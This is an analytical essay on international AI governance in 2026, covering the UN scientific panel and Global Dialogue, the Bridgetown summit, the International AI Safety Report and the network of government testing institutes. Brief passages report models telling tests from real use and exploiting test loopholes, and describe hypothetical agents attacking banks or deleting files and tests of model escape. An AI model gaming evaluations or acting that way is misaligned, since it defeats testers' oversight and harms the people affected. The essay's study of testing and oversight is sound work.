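The AI for Good Global Commission gives executives an ongoing forum with national leaders. President Paul Kagame of Rwanda, Marc Benioff of the software company Salesforce and Doreen Bogdan-Martin, who heads the International Telecommunication Union, launched it on 2 July 2026. It has roughly 44 members, according to Tanner and colleagues. They include leaders of Estonia, Kazakhstan, Namibia, Nigeria, Singapore and Togo, heads of UN agencies, and executives such as Nvidia's Huang, Amazon's Andy Jassy, Microsoft's Brad Smith and Anthropic's Jack Clark.

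The Commission is modeled on an earlier UN commission on broadband. At its first meeting, on 8 July, members made it their priority to help the 2.2 billion people who are still offline.

The seats make sense for that purpose because Jassy's company builds large data centres all over the world, which Togo's government can't do by passing a resolution. A president who meets him regularly has a better chance of learning what it would take to get one, and of complaining if nothing happens.

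The same companies sell chips, cloud computing and AI models, so connecting 2.2 billion people would bring them customers. The priority places no requirements on them for testing, incident reports or pauses. If a minister later complains that the industry ignores international cooperation, its executives can point to their seats on the Commission. But Anthropic, Microsoft and Cohere have members on the Commission and also signed the Paris Call, so it would be unfair to say that all the companies chose the Commission to avoid stricter talks.

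### Do company seats help?

Supporters of including companies in AI safety talks can cite the Seoul summit, where companies agreed to publish safety frameworks. Without the companies, the hosts would have had no frameworks to present, reviewers would have had none to assess, and legislators would have had less to build on. Governments also need someone to tell them whether a test is possible. The Nordic call asks for mandatory testing, but no company has made a commitment under it.

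Sceptics can point to the number of invitations. In the second half of 2026 an executive could discuss AI with presidents at the Commission, the King in Scotland, Trump in Washington and Macron in Paris. Each host wanted famous companies to attend, and companies may stay away if a host asks for too much. Hosts competing for attendance will therefore offer mild terms without the companies having to plan anything.

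The record so far partly fits both readings. Giving companies seats in the talks has produced documents and some disclosure, but no pause pledge that companies kept under competitive pressure, and no host has penalised a company for dropping one. Anthropic and OpenAI signed every major text of the autumn, so they don't appear to have been choosing the mildest, but signing them all is easy when none is enforceable.

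Better evidence would come from cases where a company keeps a promise against its own interests. If Google DeepMind delayed a profitable release because an outside tester under one of these agreements needed another month, that would be strong evidence for the seats. A company's support for a particular bill would be stronger evidence than an essay in favour of rules in general, especially if the bill would bind that company. If companies that were offered two texts at the same time kept choosing the one with fewer duties, whichever government had written it, that would be evidence against the seats.

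Publishing the successive drafts, which the hosts already have, would help most. If a draft said developers "will" give testers access and the final text said they "may", readers could ask who wanted the change.

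## Talks owned by all states: the United Nations process

Several drafts of the UN's main resolution on AI are online, so anyone can compare them in this way. In June 2025, the second revision of the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities* (2025) mentioned military matters only to recall that an earlier agreement had excluded them. The draft of 24 June added that the resolution itself did not deal with military AI. By 17 July, the text also excluded the military domain from the work of the two bodies that the resolution would create. Some governments evidently wanted to ensure that no UN panel would study their weapons, but the drafts don't show which governments.

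### How the General Assembly makes a mandate

The two bodies are the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. In preparation, Guterres convened an advisory body on AI in 2023. All 193 member states then adopted the Global Digital Compact in September 2024, according to Stokel-Walker's *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?* (2026).

The Compact is a political agreement and is not legally binding. Under its objective on international AI governance, one of five, governments decided to create the panel and start the dialogue, but left open how to choose the scientists and how often the dialogue would meet. Diplomats in New York spent several months on such questions, according to CADE's *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue*. The Assembly adopted resolution 79/325 without a vote on 26 August 2025,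 according to UN General Assembly records. Any member could have demanded a vote, but none did, including the United States, which rejected international control of AI at the Security Council a month later.

A resolution of this kind requires the UN's staff to support the panel and the Dialogue, whoever is Secretary-General. By contrast, British officials worked on the Bletchley summit because Rishi Sunak wanted one, and his successor could have reassigned them. But such a resolution can't oblige France to test a model or OpenAI to report an accident.

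Every member state also has a place at the Dialogue, whatever the organisers think of its views. A government that objects to the arrangements can propose new ones when the Assembly reviews them, a right that no host in the AI summit series can offer other governments.

The UN General Assembly's final resolution, *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025), requires the Secretary-General to find staff for both bodies "within existing resources". Governments, companies and foundations may contribute voluntarily, provided that the contributions are public. An AI company could therefore help pay for the panel that assesses its products.

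### Forty scientists

The panel has 40 members, who serve three-year terms and do not represent their governments. The Secretary-General issues an open call for candidates and recommends a list to the Assembly, which appoints the members. Candidates must disclose conflicts of interest, and members must keep those disclosures up to date. UN employees can't serve.

No more than two of the panel's 40 members may share a nationality or an employer. The United States and China can therefore hold at most four seats between them, or 10%, although they have about 90% of the computing power in the largest AI supercomputers. The limit makes other governments more likely to trust the panel, but it also means that few members can come from the two countries that produce most frontier models.

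One co-chair must come from a developed country and the other from a developing one. The first two are Yoshua Bengio, who also leads the scientific report begun at Bletchley, and Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines who won the Nobel Peace Prize.

The panel published its preliminary report in July 2026. It found that AI agents' capacity to handle software tasks is doubling roughly every four to seven months, while reliable methods of controlling the agents lag behind. According to Tanner and colleagues, the report also documented links between chatbots that flatter their users and severe harm to mental health. On inequality, the panel argued that access to AI is not enough for poorer countries, because they also lack the infrastructure, specialists and public administration to influence how it develops.

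The report contains no policy recommendations. Its co-chairs said that recommendations would politicise the panel's work as a source of evidence. They also had little choice, because the Assembly had asked for reports that are "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". Bengio and Ressa can therefore report that control methods are lagging, but they can't tell governments to require testing before release. The UN's climate panel works under much the same restriction.

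The Assembly has told its scientists not to recommend action, so an American official who opposes new regulation and an Indian official who wants cheaper computing power can both use the report without accepting anyone's programme. But the panel also warned that by the time the evidence on a danger is clear, it may be too late to act on it. If that is right, someone other than the panel has to recommend action while the evidence is still incomplete.

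A week after the report appeared, Jason Tucker, Virginia Dignum and three colleagues argued in a Tech Policy Press article, cited by Tanner and colleagues, that the report does not establish the panel's independence. It is unclear whether the panel has replied. The rules offer some protection. Candidates must disclose conflicts of interest, but a conflict does not disqualify them, and the resolution doesn't require the UN to publish the disclosures. Guterres, who campaigns for AI rules, also proposed the first list of members. The Assembly can check his choices by rejecting names, though diplomats may know little about the candidates' research or finances.

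### Two days in Geneva

The first Global Dialogue took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. Governments attended alongside companies, academics and campaigners, according to Global Issues' *Global push for AI governance amid warnings of ‘catastrophic harm’* (2026). The ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, Egriselda López and Rein Tammsaar, chaired it. For each session, the Assembly's president appoints one chair from a developing country and one from a developed country. The chairs choose the main topics and write a summary.

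López and Tammsaar had consulted for six months and received more than 1,500 written submissions. Even if all 193 governments had sent one each, at least 1,300 must have come from others. Safety would probably have come first in a simple count, because most other groups ranked it first, while governments put capacity-building (help with skills, computing power and institutions) first. But the UN belongs to its member states, so a process that all states own will tend to follow the governments' priorities.

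Safe and trustworthy AI was one of the programme's four themes, alongside AI's opportunities and effects, the gap between rich and poor countries, and human rights and oversight. Guterres added more subjects in his opening speech, including a child safety pledge and a demand that data centres run on renewable energy by 2030.

The range of countries was the meeting's main achievement. At Bridgetown in November, Guterres said that 111 of the participating countries had never taken part in any discussion on AI, according to a UN News report on allAfrica. This can't be literally true, because it leaves at most 82 countries with any experience of such talks, and more than 90 had signed the New Delhi Declaration five months before Geneva. He probably meant a narrower kind of discussion. Still, many of these governments had never been asked for their views on governing AI in a setting where they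 had the same right to speak as the United States.

It is less clear what developing countries gained from the talks. Several people at the discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarised saw the talks as the first genuine opportunity for these countries to shape the direction of AI governance, while others found them abstract. Annalena Baerbock, then president of the General Assembly, was asked that week how the UN could offer the Global South more than "a performative seat at the table". She answered that agreement among 193 states was "almost impossible", according to Stokel-Walker's *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?* (2026).

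In January, the NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* (2026) suggested that the Dialogue work towards a governance roadmap, with a common framework for testing frontier models as its first annex. The scientific panel would help write it. The resolution called only for a summary from López and Tammsaar, which no government has to accept.

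Rebecca Finlay, who co-led the Dialogue's discussion on safe and secure AI, argued in *We co-led the UN's dialogue on safe and secure AI* (September 2026) that the roadmap for dealing with the risks already exists. The Nordic call was published the same day, and its sponsors evidently thought that governments needed another text.

### What the Assembly has to decide after May 2027

The second session is due in New York in May 2027. Its co-chairs will have a bigger job than López and Tammsaar had, because the resolution requires them to hold consultations among governments and agree on "common understandings" about priorities for international AI governance. Those understandings will feed into a review of the Global Digital Compact, where the Assembly can also decide whether the panel and the Dialogue continue.

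The resolution places the review in the Assembly's 82nd session, which opens in September 2027, so several months may pass between the last scheduled Dialogue and a decision on its future. Tanner and colleagues instead expect the review to coincide with the May session.

The text does not make clear whether the Dialogue's mandate lapses after New York unless governments renew it, although it is usually described that way. The Assembly decided to hold the Dialogue every year and set no end date, but it named places only for 2026 and 2027 and said that it "may" consider continuing the arrangements during the review. A supporter could argue that annual meetings go on until the Assembly stops them. In practice, somebody would have to choose a place, appoint chairs and find staff, and an official is unlikely to do so without a clear instruction.

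No state has a veto in the Assembly, so if consensus failed, a majority could renew the Dialogue's mandate over American objections. That makes the Dialogue less vulnerable to one state's refusal than Burnham's Manchester Compact, which needs every G20 member. But if the United States voted against renewal, attracting a senior American to the Dialogue might be even harder.

### Bridgetown, half UN and half host

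In mid-September a reporter asked Guterres whether the coming General Assembly week was the right time for a summit on AI. He said there was no time to prepare one, but that it made "full sense at the right moment" to hold a serious international summit involving governments, companies, scientists and civil society (AP, in Jamaica Gleaner, *UN chief urges global AI cooperation*, 2026). Less than ten weeks later, he opened the Bridgetown Special Summit on AI Safety in Barbados with the prime minister, Mia Mottley.

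Guterres could act quickly because he and Mottley invited the guests, chose the subjects and issued the final text themselves, apparently without waiting for an Assembly resolution. Member states did not negotiate with one another, and in that respect Bridgetown was more like Bletchley Park than Geneva. The UN's name and staff gave the meeting a wider reach than Barbados could have had alone, and there was a better chance that the organisation would still be working on the subject a year later.

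Gill, the UN technology envoy, told Goldberg that Barbados was chosen as host because it has long argued that the countries most exposed to global problems should help shape the response. He said meeting there would also widen a debate that often centres on the countries with the most advanced AI systems. Gill also wanted the talks to cover risks from ordinary AI systems that people use without adequate safeguards. One round table dealt with managing risks and testing models, and the other with access, inclusion and languages.

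Global Issues reported that Gill cited World Bank figures showing 500 computer incident response teams in high-income countries and six in low-income countries. If an AI agent attacked banks in several poor countries on the same day, most of those countries would have nobody trained to work out what had happened.

### Who came, and what the hosts asked for

The UN expected a senior American diplomat, some Chinese experts, and ministers from Norway and Finland. Describing the Chinese participants as experts was probably deliberate, because an expert can discuss testing methods without committing Beijing to anything. It is unclear who the American and Chinese participants were, or what they said. The UN expected about 150 participants in total, while Berliner Zeitung reports more than 250.

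The closing text is the Bridgetown Call to Action on AI Safety for Humanity. Guterres's main request was for a multilateral framework for managing AI risks, including:

- shared safety measures and common approaches to testing;
- clear standards and basic transparency;
- independent evaluation and oversight of advanced models;
- help for every country to put these into practice.

Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that Guterres wanted member states to develop the framework within a year and back it with independent, credible oversight. In another passage, he asked them only to begin discussions. A government can satisfy the weaker request by sending a representative to a meeting, so the difference will matter if anyone assesses progress in November 2027.

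According to WAM (2026), Guterres wanted comparable assessments and common terms so that a test result from one country would be meaningful in another, but he did not ask for uniform rules. Gill had also mentioned learning from near misses, as Singapore proposed in October, and insurance for risks that no safeguard removes.

Nobody has a mandate to write this framework yet, because the hosts can't instruct the Assembly and the Assembly hasn't told anyone to start drafting. The consultations attached to the New York Dialogue are the most obvious place to start, but they are about priorities, and turning those into testing methods and reporting rules would take longer. A member state could also propose a resolution before then. Finland might be a candidate, since Telecompaper's *UN Special Summit on AI Safety* reported that its minister Lulu Ranne said the summit had heeded the Nordic call.

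Guterres, who leaves office at the end of December, will advise his successor to pay particular attention to control over AI, according to Mediafax's *„Omenirea trebuie să păstreze controlul asupra propriei lumi”*. The new Secretary-General must support the panel and the Dialogue because a resolution requires it, but can choose not to pursue the Bridgetown request.

### Three billion dollars that nobody has promised

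The hosts also want a Global Fund for AI Capacity-Building, with initial pledges of about $3 billion. Berliner Zeitung notes that their declaration names no donor. Split equally among 100 countries, the money would be $30 million each. That could pay for a small testing team for several years, but it would cover only a small part of the cost of a data centre.

Participants suggested regional pools of GPUs, the chips that run most AI systems, so that several Caribbean governments could share the cost of one installation instead of each paying for its own. Researchers could use the pool to test a model in local languages such as Barbadian Creole, which can reveal failures that a laboratory in California would miss. The day before the summit, the scientific panel had published a brief recommending such tests. They cannot show, however, whether an unreleased model can escape from its developer's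 computers.

The fund also matters diplomatically, because capacity-building is what governments most want from the UN. If they get a risk framework without funding, many will conclude that rich countries have again put their own worries first.

### Mottley's condition of sale

Mottley argued that small states rarely get to comment on the rules that affect them. According to TechCentral.ie's *UN chief Guterres calls for global framework to manage risks*, she also warned that inequality would grow if a few rich regions kept the capacity to develop and govern AI, and she wanted more investment in local infrastructure and training.

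At the summit, someone asked her whether a laboratory should compensate a Barbadian bank that its agent had broken into, and whether her government needed an emergency "kill switch" for the laboratory's models. According to allAfrica, she said yes to both, adding that it had to be "a condition of the sale" that a buyer could say "that's it. No more".

Her two answers, a kill switch and compensation, deal with different dangers. A kill switch would help if a ministry bought an AI system that started deleting the ministry's files. It wouldn't stop an agent from attacking the bank from a server in another country, because Barbados never bought that agent and can't cancel it. Compensation is the better remedy there, if investigators can trace the attack and a court can make a foreign company pay.

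Barbados is also a very small customer, so a large developer that disliked her condition could stop selling there and lose little revenue. Refusing would cost the developer much more if dozens of governments wrote the same clause into their purchasing contracts. The UN is a sensible place to agree on such a clause, and members could start using it without a treaty. Macron made a similar proposal in a video message to the summit, where he argued for tying market access to the Paris Call.

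### Two years to the first meeting

The most common complaint about the UN is that it is slow. More than 21 months passed between the adoption of the Compact and the opening of the first Dialogue. Britain needed five months for Bletchley. On the panel's own estimate of a doubling every four to seven months, the software capacity of AI agents would have doubled three to five times while the UN was getting ready:

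2³ = 8 and 2⁵ = 32

A diplomat who began negotiating over one generation of systems would later have been discussing systems between eight and 32 times as capable on that measure.

The UN's record on cyberattacks is no more encouraging. According to The Indian Express' *AI global governance needs China to sign on*, a group of government experts first met in 2004 and took about a decade to establish that international law applies to cyberspace. In 2015 the group produced 11 voluntary norms, including one against attacking critical infrastructure. The next round of talks broke down, and the General Assembly then set up two rival groups, one sponsored by Russia and one backed by the United States. In 2021 both groups reaffirmed the 2015 norms, which are still not binding.

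Small groups of governments can move faster than this. IPS Journal's *Everyone involved, no one in charge*, by a former G20 sherpa, points to the International Energy Agency, which followed the oil shocks of the 1970s, and the Financial Action Task Force of 1989. Small groups of rich countries founded both. These examples support starting with a small group and widening it later, which is roughly what Norway and Finland are trying to do. They don't show that 193 governments can act as quickly.

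Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) argues that rapid global progress may become politically feasible only in a crisis. If so, the UN process is useful even though it is slow, because governments would already have a scientific panel and a forum with agreed rules when a disaster happened, and wouldn't have to spend the first months arguing about whom to invite. The argument is less convincing because July's attack on Hugging Face led to nothing more than speeches in the Assembly.

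### Why the subject became so wide

The Assembly gave the Dialogue seven areas to discuss, from safe systems and human rights to open-source software, and asked it to serve the UN's development goals. Discussion of frontier risk has to share time with all of them. Military AI, where mistakes could be most deadly, is excluded and stayed off the agenda at Bridgetown. UN members have discussed autonomous weapons in separate talks for more than ten years, and governments recently extended those talks until 2028.

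Renata Dwan of the UN Foundation, who worked on the Compact, described how this came about in an interview with Goldberg, *The Evolution of AI Diplomacy at the UN*. During the Compact negotiations, some developing countries suspected that "safety" was a way to deny them the technology, and feared another version of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, with a few countries keeping AI for themselves. Dwan sees new and growing agreement since then that governments need to talk about safety and risk.

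The wide agenda may have helped to produce that agreement. A government that has just discussed computing power for Africa has less reason to suspect that the talks on testing are a trick. But a wide agenda leaves too little time to settle the details of testing. Pouget, Dennis and colleagues (2024) proposed a two-track approach in *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI’s Risks*, with a UN-led process taking the broad questions. That division of labour seems right for science, and it would probably work for diplomacy as well.

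### No testers and no lever

Gabriel Accascina, a former official at the UN Development Programme, argues in *UN Approaching AI From Wrong Side* (2026) that the UN deals with AI at the wrong stage, once the technology reaches people, and has no real presence where companies build and release it. No multilateral body has technical staff who can examine a laboratory's work. British and American institutes test frontier models, and he asks why the other 191 states should not have the same assurance.

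His precedent is the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors work inside nuclear facilities. But in the essay's original version, *The UN Is Looking at AI From the Wrong Side* (2026), he suggests starting with a small permanent evaluation unit built from what the UN already owns, such as its computing centre. Laboratories would extend their voluntary agreements with the British and American governments to include this unit. He believes this would benefit the laboratories, because they could cite a passed evaluation as a credential.

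The plan is cheap and worth trying, but getting access to new models would be harder than it assumes. Nuclear inspectors get into a plant because its government has accepted inspections under a treaty. A UN tester would depend on a company's goodwill and probably on the White House's permission too, since the administration made Britain, its closest ally, wait for new models this autumn. It is unlikely to hand them to an organisation where Russia and China have permanent seats on the Security Council. The laboratories may not think it worth arguing with the White House for a credential they can already get in London.

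Dwan and Gill acknowledge the political side of this problem in an article on international AI safety cited by Berliner Zeitung. They point out that the United States and China did not support earlier central safety initiatives. That is true of the Nordic and Paris calls, though both countries signed at Bletchley and New Delhi. Berliner Zeitung also found no sign that either country had committed to the Bridgetown appeal, and notes that Gill helped to organise the summit.

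### What a seat for everyone is worth

Guterres answers that the UN has the legitimacy to lead because it is the only body where the whole world is represented. That legitimacy matters more for decisions that only work if many governments accept them, such as what counts as a serious AI incident or which office in each country should receive a warning about one, though it won't secure access to AI laboratories. If the G20 defined a serious incident, the 97 states without a seat there would have had no part in writing the definition, and they could fairly ask why they should hire people to apply it.

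The UN can also connect projects that began separately. Tech Policy Press' *AI Will Affect Everyone’s Future. Its Governance Can’t Belong to a Few* calls for the Dialogue to turn the panel's evidence into direction for policymakers and link it to the work of national testing institutes. One participant in the July discussion compared this role to conducting an orchestra. Oweke warns in *The World Is Trying to Govern AI. The UN Wants In* that failure could speed up the split into incompatible national rules and make cross-border harm harder to manage.

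The UN is poorly suited to testing models that are about to be released, but it is a good place for states to agree whom to contact when a model causes damage abroad. Its members haven't yet given it that task. Resolution 79/325 provides for discussion and evidence, and Guterres asked for more than that at a summit where no government had to vote.

| Who decides? | Panel and Global Dialogue | Bridgetown summit |
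|---|---|---|
| Invitations | All member states attend the Dialogue by right; the Assembly appoints the panel from the Secretary-General's list | The UN and Barbados |
| Agenda | The Assembly sets the range; the co-chairs choose the main topics | The UN and Barbados |
| Text | The Assembly negotiates resolutions; the panel writes its own reports; the co-chairs write the summary | The two hosts, with no negotiation |
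| Money and staff | UN staff within existing resources, plus voluntary contributions | The hosts; the proposed fund has no named donors |
| Follow-up | The Assembly, at its review of the Compact | UN member states, if they choose to take it up |
| Next host | The Assembly chose Geneva and New York; nothing is fixed after 2027 | No rule |

The left-hand column describes the closest that frontier AI diplomacy has come to multilateral ownership. Mottley could ask the Assembly to change any of those answers, and her country's vote would count as much as that of the United States. But to find out whether a new model is dangerous, she will still have to ask a government that can test it.

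## Shared technical work that depends on one government

Mottley would probably ask Britain, where AISI regularly tests new models before release. Britain also supports the International AI Safety Report, which leaders requested at Bletchley Park, and a network of government testing institutes, which leaders backed at Seoul. Both are joint projects that publish their results for every government to use.

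Both have lasted longer than any host's turn in the AI summit series. The Safety Report also continued after the British government that commissioned it lost the general election of July 2024.

### Who writes the International AI Safety Report

The Safety Report summarises research on what general-purpose AI can do, what risks it poses and how to manage them. Britain chose Yoshua Bengio to chair it. The second full edition appeared in February 2026.

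Governments take part by each nominating one person to an Expert Advisory Panel. The UK government's list from July 2025 includes Canada's chief science adviser, a professor from the Chinese Academy of Sciences, Sony's chief technology officer for Japan, and Amandeep Singh Gill for the UN. It covers the 28 countries from Bletchley Park plus Mexico and New Zealand. Norway, Finland and Barbados have no nominee, so Britain's 2023 invitations still largely determine which governments can comment on a draft.

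The United States seems to have dropped out. A lawyer from its Commerce Department was on the July 2025 list, but the country is not among the 29 that Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) name in the latest edition. The reason is unclear.

More than 30 writers produce the text under Bengio, who is ultimately responsible for it. Outside specialists read early drafts. The nominees then comment on a full version, as do a group of senior academics and reviewers from companies and civil society. The 18 companies that commented on the 2026 edition included Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI. The writers accept comments "where appropriate", and no nominee can veto a sentence. Governments have more power over the UN's climate panel, because they approve the summaries of its reports line by line.

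The UK government's *International AI Safety Report* (2024), a notice about the advisers, sets out the rules for handling disagreement. The writers should present the debate objectively and explain where and why experts disagree. Everyone involved should look for consensus, and the text can record dissenting views if differences remain. A nominee who thinks a chapter exaggerates the danger of biological weapons may therefore get an objection published, but can't delete the chapter.

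Britain funds the work, as Rebecca Finlay notes in Tech Policy Press. Nine of the 14 secretariat staff named in the 2026 edition work at AISI, and the other five work at Mila, an AI research institute in Montreal that Bengio founded. The British Crown owns the text but publishes it under an open licence, so another government could legally copy and update it.

### What the 2026 edition added

The second edition is narrower than the first. Bengio and his colleagues left out bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage to concentrate on "emerging risks", those that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. They also added more specific forecasts, drawing on research by the OECD and the Forecasting Research Institute. They thought that by 2030 progress could slow, continue at its current rate, or accelerate dramatically if AI systems began to speed up AI research.

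Their most awkward finding for governments was that more models can now tell a test from real use, and some exploit loopholes in the tests. A dangerous ability could therefore go unnoticed until after release.

The report's writers published an interim update in October 2025 because they thought the field was moving too fast for one report a year, according to Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio*.

Bengio's team also narrowed the Safety Report's scope to avoid duplicating the work of the UN's scientific panel, which he co-chairs. The panel's preliminary report covers seven areas, including the economy, human rights, democracy and child safety, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). The two efforts still overlap, since the Safety Report has a section on jobs and Bengio used the launch of the panel's report to warn that science can't rule out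 catastrophic harm from AI.

Bengio leads both the UN panel and the Safety Report, so the two are unlikely to contradict each other openly. They differ more in who decides whether they continue. The General Assembly can let the panel lapse, while another edition of the Safety Report needs a commission from Britain or a new sponsor.

Neither body recommends policies, although readers don't always notice this. IISD's *Expert report identifies AI risks, recommends solutions* says the 2026 edition recommends using several layers of risk management together. That is technical advice, but a minister could easily turn it into a regulation.

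### Ten members and three joint tests

The United States arranged to host the first meeting of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco in November 2024, days before a British conference for AI developers there, according to The Independent's *UK to hold conference of developers in Silicon Valley*. The founders were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States. Kenya was the only African member. China, India and the countries of Latin America did not join.

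American, British and Singaporean testers had already run a first joint exercise that October and November. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes reports that they tested Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta lets anyone download, on three public question sets covering school mathematics, reading comprehension, and general knowledge in several languages. None of these measures a dangerous ability. The testers wanted to see how their methods affected the results, so they met weekly and recorded settings such as the randomness allowed in the model's answers and the maximum answer length. They also used two software platforms, Britain's Inspect and Singapore's Moonshot.

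The way a laboratory runs a test can change a model's score. Suppose one laboratory cuts off answers after 100 words and another allows 500. If the model usually explains its working before giving the result, the first laboratory will mark it wrong on many questions it would have answered correctly with more space. A government that compared the two scores might wrongly conclude that the model had improved.

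The second exercise tested whether models follow safety rules equally well in different languages. Singapore, Japan and Britain led it, with help from Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Kenya and South Korea, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). The United States is not on that list. The participants tried more than 6,000 translated prompts on two downloadable models in ten languages, including English, Mandarin, Farsi, Kiswahili and Telugu. In their joint report, they found that the strength of the models' safeguards varied with the language and the type of harm. They also used an AI system to mark the answers, and found its marks more reliable in some languages than in others.

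This is useful to Kenya, because a developer in California may never check whether its model refuses a dangerous request in Kiswahili.

In July 2025 the same three countries led a third exercise, on AI agents. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025) lists the exercise's subjects as fraud, cybersecurity and leaks of sensitive information. The participants focused on how to run such tests and did not try to rank the agents.

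They had good reason to start there, because an agent can complete a task and still do something harmful along the way, which a tester who checks only the result will miss. Sayash Kapoor, one of the Safety Report's writers, said in November 2026 that there was still no standard process for testing how safely agents act in the real world, even for a task as simple as booking a flight.

### A new name and a British coordinator

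In December 2025 the members met in San Diego and renamed the network the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), dropping the word "safety". Britain became its coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributes the new name to the group's evolving priorities and the pace of AI development. The British and American institutes had already dropped "safety" from their names, so the network was probably also following two of its most important members.

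As coordinator, Britain helps shape the joint work. It has no evident power to give another country's institute instructions.

The network had the same ten members when it met in Seoul in July 2026, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). They had just finished their first guidance for independent evaluators, which explains how to define a test's purpose, choose suitable questions, make results comparable and keep proper logs. It also covers elicitation, which means getting a model to perform as well as it can. Testers who skip this step may declare a model harmless because they prompted it poorly.

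The NAAIMES (2026) guidance calls independent evaluators crucial to "trusted adoption" of advanced AI. Persuading businesses to buy AI is a different aim from preventing a catastrophe, though a good test can serve both.

The network planned to work on agents next, and in November the Paris Call named it as a basis for a common testing framework. It is unclear whether the members have met since July or how a new country would join. Britain has meanwhile made separate arrangements with individual governments. On 13 October it agreed with Canada, already a fellow member, to share information on frontier risks and explore coordinated evaluations, according to the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026). A month later, British and Norwegian ministers said their institutes would share good practice on testing, although Norway isn't in the network. The two agreements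 tie Canada and Norway more closely to Britain without linking them more closely to each other.

### Who sees a model before its release

The joint guidance is public, so Barbados can use it tomorrow. Barbados can also download Inspect without charge. It can't download an unreleased model.

A developer that lets outsiders test such a model risks having it stolen or letting a competitor learn what it can do. The testers may also need a version with weaker safeguards, to learn what a criminal could do after getting round them. Developers therefore prefer a few institutes with secure computers and staff they already know. The American institute had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some on unreleased models, according to The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models*.

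Governments that share a testing method still depend on whichever government has access to the model, because developers agree on access with one government at a time. If AISI finds that an unreleased model can attack a power grid, it can warn the other members of the network, but it can't simply pass them the model to check. They have to accept its finding or wait for the release.

*Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that AISI itself has no legal power to make a company share a model.

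### Seventeen days without access

Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without showing it to AISI first. It was the first time the company had left the institute out of pre-release testing, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that no organisation outside the United States had received the model.

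The White House had also asked Anthropic and OpenAI to let American agencies test new models first. An American official said this had been the policy "with every new frontier model", according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models*. But AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release, so either American testers had finished testing it first or the policy was less consistent than the official suggested.

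American officials could reasonably want to fix weaknesses in their own systems before even a friendly country learned about them. A short delay does Britain little harm if the company also postpones the model's release. If the company releases the model on schedule, British testers get it at the same time as everyone else, and their warnings are much less useful.

Access returned after 17 days. Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, said the King's meeting in Scotland had made the breakthrough possible. Asked whether the agreement would last, he said that a country relying on other people's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*. The day after Narayan's announcement, Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions* that the American administration had not published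 its framework for frontier models, so outsiders couldn't tell whether it bars companies from sharing them with foreign governments.

### Who controls the two projects

| Who decides? | International AI Safety Report | Network of institutes |
|---|---|---|
| Invitations | Britain set the list of countries, and each government picks its own nominee | The founders; no known rule for admitting others |
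| Agenda | Bengio and the writers, within the subject agreed at Bletchley | The members, with Britain coordinating |
| Text | Bengio and the writers; the nominees only advise | The members jointly for guidance; each institute for its own papers |
| Money and staff | Britain, with some of the staff at Mila | Each government pays for its own institute |
| Follow-up | Each government, if it chooses | Each institute, if it chooses |
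| Next host | Britain would have to commission another edition or hand it over | Britain coordinates, with no known end date |

The network is closer to multilateral ownership, because several members can lead a test and each covers its own costs. The Safety Report gives governments less control, but this protects its scientists from interference by any government, including Britain, which funds it. British ministers could end the series more easily than they could change what a report says.

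### What happened when governments lost interest

Joint work could stop if the priorities of the government supporting it change. Britain and the United States showed that such priorities can shift when they changed the names and missions of their AI safety institutes in 2025.

When Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute that February, it dropped its work on bias and freedom of expression to concentrate on the most serious risks, according to Cronicaweb's *Keir Starmer elige seguridad de inteligencia artificial*, a Spanish version of a British press report. It continued to house the Safety Report's staff, helped lead two of the joint tests and later took on the coordinator's role, so Britain arguably did more joint work after the name change than before.

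The Safety Report dropped bias as a topic a year after AISI did. Its writers had full control over the text and gave their own reasons, so the timing is weak evidence of British pressure. But any government that relied on both for evidence about biased AI systems had no vote on either decision and now has to look elsewhere.

The American case is more worrying. In 2025 the Trump administration renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a turn away from safety, according to FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members*. In April 2026 the White House forced out the centre's new director within days. In June officials told the centre to stop publishing its assessments of models, according to *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal report carried by Hindustan Times.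 The centre continued to test models for the government, but the other members of the network could now read the results only if Washington shared them.

By November the centre had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and it still had no permanent head. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026). Former officials told the AP that the staff now report informally to the White House. Critics fear political interference, while others think being closer to the president could bring the centre more money.

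Joint work can evidently survive when one large member does less. As the United States withdrew from parts of it, Singapore, Japan and Britain organised tests without the Americans, and Bengio's team published without an American nominee. The United States remained a member of the network, whose guidance builds on an American technical document.

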